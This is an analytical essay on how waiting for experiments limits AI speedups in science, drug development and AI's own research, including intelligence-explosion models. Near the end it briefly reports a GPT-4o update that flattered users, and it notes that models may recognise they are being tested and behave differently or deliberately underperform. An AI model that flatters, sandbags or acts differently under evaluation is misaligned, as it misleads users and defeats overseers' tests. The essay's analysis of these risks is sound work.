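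This is a good argument about tools such as gene editors, because a laboratory can find out within days or weeks whether an editor changes the right gene. It is weaker for the treatments that doctors make with those tools, because the treatments may take years to test. In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), MIT FutureTech agrees with forecasters like Amodei about the direction of change but is "cautiously ambivalent" about its size.

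### How waiting limits the speedup

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI, explains the limit with a shopping trip. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a shopper spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

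The same arithmetic applies to a research project:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − f)/a + f/A]

Here f is the share of the project's time that researchers spend waiting on experiments, a is the speedup of all other work, and A is the speedup of the experiments. If waiting takes half the time and AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the project finishes only about twice as fast. If the experiments also go 10 times as fast, it finishes about 18 times as fast.

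| Share of time spent waiting | Experiments no faster | Experiments 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 53 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |

Amodei's tenfold speedup would require experiments to go about five times as fast in a project that spends half its time waiting, and about nine times as fast in one that spends 90 per cent of its time waiting. Researchers can achieve this with quicker experiments, fewer rounds of them, or both. Running half as many rounds, each in a fifth of the time, gives an A of 10. Testing more candidates at once doesn't shorten a round, but it may reduce the number of rounds.

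Some projects also need a final check in real time. Suppose a project takes 20 years, with 10 years of thinking and analysis, 8 years of experiments that AI can shorten and a 2-year trial that it can't. With the same speedups of 100 for thinking and analysis and 10 for experiments, the project takes 2.9 years, and the trial accounts for more than two-thirds of that. The overall speedup falls from 18 to 7. If the trial takes 5 of the original 20 years, leaving 5 years of experiments that AI can shorten, the speedup is 3.6.

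A company could skip the final check and risk a late failure. The average time to reach a sound design is then:

average time = T + (T + L) × p/(1 − p)

T is the time it takes to develop a design, p is the chance that the design has a fault the early tests miss, and L is how long the fault takes to appear in use. The formula assumes that the company starts again after each failure. If T is 1.1 years and L is 5 years, a 25 per cent chance of a hidden fault raises the average from 1.1 years to 3.1, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 7.2. Most of the extra time is spent waiting for faults to appear, and customers have the faulty product in the meantime, as happened with GE's compressors.

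### An engine in 20 months

In an online debate about how fast AI could change the world, one participant estimated an engineering speedup that relies on accelerated testing. In the example, an AI does ten years of engine design in a day and proposes 1,000 candidates. A factory makes them all in a month, and a second month of running them hot and under extreme load stands in for years of use. After ten rounds, which take 20 months, the AI has a better engine than any on sale. Human engineers would take 100 years.

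The participant called this a speedup of 50, though the figures give 60, and contrasted it with the millionfold speedups that others expected from faster thinking. The result depends heavily on how human engineers spend their time. If they take ten years over each round and only two months of that goes on making and testing engines, f is less than 2 per cent. If making and testing took two of the ten years and AI couldn't shorten them, the speedup couldn't exceed 5.

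The example also assumes that the accelerated test is accurate. It would not be if some kinds of wear appeared only after five years of normal running.

| What happens | Total time | Speedup over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerated test is right | 20 months | 60 |
| The final design passes a five-year check | 6.7 years | 15 |
| It fails, and the AI needs two more rounds and a second five-year check | 12 years | 8 |
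| Every round needs a five-year test | 51 years | 2 |

Human engineers would need these checks too, but a single five-year check adds little to 100 years. The participant also considered a cleverer AI that needed only three rounds. This would raise the speedup from 60 to 200 without a final check, but only from 15 to 18 with a five-year check.

### Finding a faster test or needing fewer

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that the shopping trip makes the limit look stricter than it is, because better thinking can replace some experiments. A good enough reasoner might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many crude tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one experiment and then separate the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its guesses is correct.

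Engineers and scientists have already done some of these things. Researchers added plutonium-238 to test ageing faster. Severson's team found a warning of battery failure in voltage measurements that battery testers already knew how to make. Engineers at the neutrino observatory in China put twice as many power units as needed on each board, so they didn't have to know exactly how long each unit would last.

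Some of the failures also came with warnings that people missed or misjudged. An AI that compared every test report with similar cases might have stopped GE's compressor because of its worn bearings. Torcetrapib is a harder case because the warning was only a rise in blood pressure. An AI that rejected every drug with a worrying side effect would reject many good ones.

The supplement's main historical example is general relativity. Einstein's theory correctly described Mercury's orbit, which Newton's did not, so careful physicists could accept it before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919. The supplement adds that a civilisation with satellites could have tested the theory with clocks in less than a day. But relativity is a compact law that applies everywhere, whereas how long a plastic lasts can depend on a single additive, and old data may contain nothing about a material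 that nobody has made before.

The Human Genome Project is a closer comparison. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after they had improved their methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. However, sequencing produces a result as soon as the DNA has been read, so the researchers never had to wait for anything to age.

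AI may make an experiment more useful even if it can't shorten it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that AI can compare hypotheses with far more earlier results than one person could, and use those results to design a better next experiment. This raises A in the time formula because the project needs fewer rounds.

### Where scientists' time goes now

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about a quarter.

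Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make and test a protein to check a prediction about it. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that the survey did not assess how good the untested hypotheses were. A growing backlog could therefore mean that scientists have more good ideas than they can test, or only that they are producing more ideas.

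Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI and modelled how much AI could increase research output. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that researchers in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials spend about 40 per cent of their working hours on hands-on tasks, compared with about 4 per cent in most other fields.

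| Scenario | Computer science | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses today's AI fully | 2.0 times the output | 1.4 times (chemistry) |
| AI does 75% of the work that isn't hands-on | About 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
| AI does all of the work that isn't hands-on | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

The ceiling of 16 comes from the assumption that AI can do $95 worth of a researcher's work for $6. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the results are presented as scenarios, not forecasts.

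These scenarios probably understate how much slow experiments delay a single project, because they count hours of work and not hours of waiting. A biologist may spend ten minutes putting cells into an incubator and then wait three days for them to grow. Hiring more technicians would increase the laboratory's output, but each batch would still take three days. A project could therefore spend much more than 40 per cent of its time waiting, even if hands-on work took only 40 per cent of the researchers' hours.

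OpenAI's data also show AI helping mainly with desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Nearly all scientists in an OpenAI survey expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the question was about a hypothetical discovery ten years away. The result measures scientists' expectations and is weak evidence of how much AI has sped up discovery so far.

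### Better guesses and automated laboratories

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. For example, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before publishing the answer, he described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system, which within two days ranked the team's explanation first among five. Starting with that idea could have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

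Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. The sample was very small, and the tests used cells, not patients. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, as doing in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. If that saves six months of a ten-year drug programme, it shortens the programme by only 5 per cent, unless the better choice of drug also prevents later failures.

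Protein design shows how better guesses can save money without saving much time. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that its AI designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent typically, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. With a success rate of 12 per cent, a laboratory must test about 24 designs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that binds. With 30 per cent, it needs only 9. But a laboratory can test all 24 in parallel, and the tests take weeks however many designs there are, so the higher success rate saves time only if it reduces the number of rounds.

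Automation can shorten the gaps between experiments. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes software that cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's instruments from the usual weeks or months to hours or minutes, and lets AI run them around the clock. An instrument that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 can do about four times as many experiments. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

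A fast laboratory also has to measure the right thing. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. People still had to check the results, and in 2024 other chemists who re-examined the X-ray measurements argued that none of the products was new and that the software had misidentified many of them.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both chose the biological target and designed the molecule. It is intended for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico says going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

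In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, compared with 20 millilitres less for those on the placebo. This is encouraging, because the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Lung capacity is also an early indicator, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients will live longer.

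The drug REC-994 shows the risk of relying on such early results. The company Recursion had used automated imaging of cells to identify it as a possible treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. After 12 months, scans suggested that the higher dose might be shrinking the lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, has got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials companies run before asking for approval. Psoriasis is a favourable case because doctors can see within a few months whether a patient's skin has cleared, so they don't need a surrogate to judge whether the drug works.

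Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had passed each stage of testing by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, much better than the usual rate. In phase 2, where companies first look for a benefit to patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, but the pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was no better than people at choosing which biological process to target.

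Faster discovery alone would have a limited effect on drug development. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in people. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall from 12 years to 8, a 1.5-fold speedup. AI could do more by preventing failures, since only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Doubling that share would produce twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if the trials were no faster.

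### A catalyst and a 25-year solar material

The possible speedup depends on how soon researchers can observe the result they care about. A chemist can often measure a catalyst's activity within hours, under conditions close to those in a factory. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the ones it started with. AI could plausibly speed up this kind of search tenfold or more.

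Over months or years, the catalyst can also wear out as heat makes its metal particles clump together and impurities block its surface. An accelerated test may speed up one of these processes more than the other, as happened with some rubbers. But a factory can monitor its catalyst and replace it if it wears out early. Replacing it early would be expensive but usually manageable, so the company doesn't have to wait for years of real-time data.

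A solar material that must last 25 years is much harder to check. NREL's combined test cracked the AAA backsheet 10 to 17 times as fast as outdoor use did. Simulating 25 years would therefore take 1.5 to 2.5 years, and three rounds in a row would take 4.5 to 7.5 years. But the acceleration factor would apply only to that kind of cracking. A perovskite material might recover at night or fail in ways the test doesn't reproduce.

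AI could help most by rejecting weak materials early and choosing which ones to test outdoors. A manufacturer could sell the best material with a shorter warranty while outdoor tests continued, although the owners of a large solar farm might not accept that risk.

### A cancer drug

Surrogate endpoints such as tumour shrinkage shorten a cancer drug's development by only about 11 months, so AI is unlikely to speed it up much just by finding a better surrogate.

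Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A large effect takes far less evidence to detect. A trial needs about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in the death rate, but only about 37 to detect a 60 per cent reduction. In an aggressive cancer, doctors might see a benefit that large within months. Amodei also points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks about a year per drug would be compatible with his forecast if researchers needed only a few attempts.

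The vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of a drug that prevents a slow cancer from returning would still have to wait for the cancer to return in untreated patients. Some side effects also take years to appear. Amodei cites CAR-T therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, as an example of a major advance. The FDA approved the first such treatment in 2017, and in 2024 it required a warning that the treatment could occasionally cause a new cancer of the immune cells. The benefit still outweighed the risk for these very ill patients, but the same risk might be unacceptable in a drug that healthy people took to prevent cancer.

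### An anti-ageing drug

A large effect helps much less with ageing, because the benefit builds up slowly. Suppose a drug halved the rate at which people aged. After two years, someone taking it would be biologically one year younger than someone who wasn't. Since an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, that person's risk would be only 8 per cent lower, and after five years about 20 per cent lower. Even a drug this good would look unimpressive in a short trial that counted deaths.

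Amodei recognises the problem and suggests that the most important requirement may be a reliable measure of biological age that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing. None of today's epigenetic clocks has been shown to meet that requirement. AI might find a better one in stored blood samples from people whose later health is known, but researchers would still have to check it in long trials, perhaps again for each new type of drug.

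Researchers can save time by studying short-lived animals. A rat lives for about three years, so they can observe its whole life more than 20 times as fast as a person's. Amodei notes that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. But animals don't always die of the same things as people. Many strains of laboratory mice die mostly of cancer, whereas heart disease is the leading cause of death in people. A drug could therefore greatly extend a mouse's life by preventing cancer but do much less for a person.

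### Running slow trials in parallel

Amodei's forecast is about the overall rate of progress, so it doesn't require every trial to be shorter. If AI produced ten times as many good drugs and companies tested them all at once, patients would get new treatments at ten times the rate, and the length of the trials would only delay when that increase began. This is probably the best reply to the argument that medicine can't speed up much because a trial can take five years. Materials researchers could also run tests in parallel by putting thousands of promising samples outdoors now, before they know which ones they will need.

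Parallel trials help less when one result determines what to test next. Only two five-year trials can run one after the other in ten years, however many others run alongside them. Companies would also need enough patients. If each trial of an anti-ageing drug needed 37,000 people, testing 100 drugs at once would require 3.7 million people.

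## What this means for AI speeding up its own research

AI research looks like the easiest kind of science to speed up. Its experiments run on computers, so they don't need patients or 25 years of outdoor exposure, and the smallest models train in under an hour. Improvements also make the AIs doing the research more capable, so each advance could speed up the next.

### The feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether software could improve faster and faster without new chips once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. They use "software" to mean everything except hardware, including a model's design, its training data and the tools it uses. Training a large model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so a company that had just trained one could use the same chips to run perhaps millions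 of copies. The copies would find ways to make the software more efficient, which would let the chips run even more copies.

The loop speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. Whether the loop then speeds up depends on how many more papers each doubling takes than the last.

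| Doubling | Researchers | Time if each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | Time if it takes 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.8 months | 0.8 months |

In the last column, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real progress would run into physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away those are.

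Eth and Davidson use a number, r, for how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At exactly 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for kinds of progress that such estimates miss, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 for AI software.

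They then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when researchers had more and more compute for experiments. Some discoveries may also have been easy only because nobody had worked at that scale before. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM fits this explanation. A company with a fixed number of chips would have no new scale to explore.

The revised range includes values on both sides of 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. But even if progress slowed over time, it could be fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

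Training time is another obstacle, because a company can't produce a better model every week if each one takes two months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that it could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could train a model with 10 times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. If each run were only 10 per cent shorter, they would take 20 months.

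### Whether thinking can replace compute

AI research needs both thinking and compute, and automation would suddenly make thinking abundant. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a researcher who plans carefully may need fewer experiments. Two inputs are complements if they have to be used together, like bicycle frames and wheels. Extra frames are useless without more wheels.

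The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where two inputs fall between these extremes. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula for the pace of progress, with equal weight on each input, is:

pace = [½ × computeᵖ + ½ × thinkingᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

If compute stays fixed and thinking increases 1,000-fold, the formula gives very different results depending on σ.

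| σ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share of their research budgets on people to make use of the cheaper compute. Instead, the share spent on compute grew, which implies that the two are substitutes, with σ at about 2.58.

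But the number of experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the largest models may matter more than raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even as compute got cheaper. The companies' growing spending on compute then looks like an attempt to relieve a shortage. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of these experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

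So the same 27 data points put σ at either end of the table, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

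### How small the experiments can be

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well small runs predict large ones. Suppose a company has as much compute for research as it uses to train its largest model. It can run one full-size experiment, or 1,000 experiments that each use a thousandth of the compute. If each small experiment is as informative as the full-size one, the company gets 1,000 times as many useful results.

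Whitfill and Wu show that this advantage would not change whether progress keeps accelerating. If thinking and full-size experiments are complements, extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of full size makes research faster, but progress still slows as ideas get harder to find. To avoid that slowdown, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning from experiments a ten-thousandth of full size and later a hundred-thousandth.

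The evidence on small runs partly supports both sides. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller runs, but researchers still disagree about whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW in larger models. An AI company could extrapolate far from small runs on some questions but hardly at all on others, and the questions that still needed large runs would increasingly slow its research.

Davidson is more optimistic in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments researchers could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. However,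 researchers also gained access to larger scales during those years, which may have led to new discoveries that made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI. One study of American manufacturing put σ at about 0.7, which would limit AI progress to roughly six times its present pace however many AI researchers a company had. But such studies usually compare cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies only about twofold, while automation could multiply the amount of thinking that goes into AI research by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

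His other replies are that AI researchers could save compute by designing better experiments, stopping them as soon as the answer was clear, and concentrating on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools around a finished model. Some of these savings depend on predicting a final result from an early one, and researchers who stop a run halfway can pick the wrong optimiser.

Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could, within a year, improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. He calls these numbers very tentative.

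### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the question by describing three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of time and talent. It does not estimate σ.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
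| Their ability | Today's median | Today's usual mix | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year gives them 50 years of work. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp achieves in a year. One guess is that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a speedup of at least 10, with a best guess of about 20.

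This is a useful challenge to anyone who thinks only compute matters, because they would have to believe that SlowCorp could do nearly as well as NormalCorp. But the 20-fold figure is a judgement about imaginary companies, and the two steps may not be alike. A week is very little time to start any project, so SlowCorp might do badly for reasons that don't apply to the second step. Having more of a resource may also help much less than having too little hurts, as with water for a crop. The author recognises both problems but doubts that the second matters much, since AI research has kept advancing while its compute increased more than ten-million-fold.

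The thought experiment also assumes that AI has already matched the best human researchers, that it is cheap to run, and that the copies don't all have the same ideas. Under the previous section's time formula, a 20-fold speedup is hard to reach if researchers now spend half their time waiting for experiments. Even if all their other work went 50 times as fast, they would have to get what they need from experiments about 12 times as fast, with no more compute.

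One commenter doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models, or training from human feedback, by running any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Such models may be too weak to show whether either method works. A reply suggested that a company could aim for a smaller final model, perhaps with a thousandth of the training compute, so that it could run experiments near full size. This would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. If the company really could make progress 20 times as fast, it would make up the loss in about two and a half months.

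### Experiments that have to wait for each other

In the thought experiment, AutomatedCorp has 50 years to run its experiments one after another, while a real company would have only one year. The author asks readers to ignore this difference. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers the lack of time for sequential experiments one of the main limits on automated research.

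Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers work on it, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over. In the usual economic models, by contrast, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time.

Some computations in an AI experiment can't start until others have finished, a property Trammell calls serial depth. In training, for example, each update to a model starts from the result of the last one. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't necessarily shorten each one. If ten runs each depend on the one before, they take ten months at a month each, or ten hours at an hour each. A reliable small-scale proxy therefore saves time as well as compute, while a question that only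 a full-size run can answer takes a lot of both.

The researchers also have to divide up their work. A million copies of one model may think of the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share code and results instantly and need no training when they join a project, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

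After that, progress depends on how quickly companies get better at using many researchers at once.

| How fast the ability to work in parallel improves | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating |

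Nobody knows which row is right. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools make larger groups useful.

This would be an inexpensive way to measure something forecasters now have to guess. But agents can test an idea on NanoGPT within minutes and score it with a single number, so the result would be better evidence about coordination than about serial depth. The same agents might interfere with each other much sooner on a problem where every test took a month.

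### Google's evidence

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It said that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of AI capability had risen steadily, and the new model scored above that trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

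These findings are compatible, because writing code is only part of AI research and the other parts still take time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI doing the same research tasks more cheaply from AI taking over tasks that only people could do before. Research tasks are complements in this model, so cheaper AI can't make up for a shortage of people to do the tasks AI can't. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it can't show how much those limits would add to the delay.

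Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more positive a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is much less than the fully automated research that Eth and Davidson consider.

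A company that releases models more often isn't necessarily improving them faster, because each improvement may be smaller. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The fourth, Neon, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of model intelligence, one point more than the model before it, and cost about 17 per cent less per task.

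Kavukcuoglu's remark may be compatible with the October report. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its usual rate. The report is better evidence of overall speed because it compares results with an earlier trend. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence about today's AI, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

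Single improvements are easier to measure. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 improvements of that size.

### Results that arrive in hours and results that take months

AI researchers can watch a model's loss while it trains, and a computer can grade its answers to math or coding problems within minutes. But they may have to wait months to learn whether the model is useful at work or safe for millions of people.

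*State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, doubts an intelligence explosion partly because real AI research is much messier than improving a narrow signal such as loss. AI systems can try thousands of changes to improve such a signal, but the essay describes researchers poking around in data and following hunches. It also warns that companies buy training data that closely resembles popular tests. Scores then rise faster than general ability, much as a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint without treating the disease.

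Part of the essay is out of date, since it asked why AI had made no discoveries and AI has now made many. But the clearest examples are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

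A reader who expects an intelligence explosion replied to the Interconnects essay that forecasts of very fast progress already allow for messy research. Those forecasts are based on AI that is better than people at every part of the job, including the hunches. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI will lack judgement, but it doesn't address the wait for evidence. Even an AI with excellent judgement may have to wait to see how people use a model.

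OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that quick signals can mislead. In April 2025 the company updated the model, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like an answer more without making it any better.

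| What researchers want to know | How long they wait | How well they can predict it early |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a large model | Weeks or months of training | Often well, from small models |
| Scores on checkable problems | Minutes or hours after training | Well for some tests, poorly for others |
| Whether people work better with the model | Weeks or months of use | Poorly, if the early indicator is whether they like it |
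| Rare faults | Until enough people have used it | Partly, with very large tests |
| Slow effects on users | Months or years | No well-tested early indicator |

Of the slow experiments, searches for rare faults are the easiest to speed up. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a company needs about three million test conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. AI systems could play the users and hold those conversations in parallel, perhaps within a day. The test would work only if the simulated users behaved like real ones. An AI company could fail to anticipate what people will ask, just as Intel failed to anticipate the voltages in customers' computers.

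Tests for slow effects on users can't be shortened in this way. If people began to lose a skill after relying on a model for six months, a million one-day tests would not reveal it. Safety tests are also difficult because a model, unlike steel, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this problem and on whether the model deliberately underperforms.

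Faster research would make these waits matter more. Suppose a company takes six months to develop a model and then watches it in use for three months before building on it. If AI made development 20 times as fast, the full cycle would shrink from nine months to 3.3, a speedup of only 2.7 times. The company could start the next model without waiting, but it would then finish about ten more models within the three months. If each model helped to build the next, a fault that took three months to appear could already have spread to all ten.
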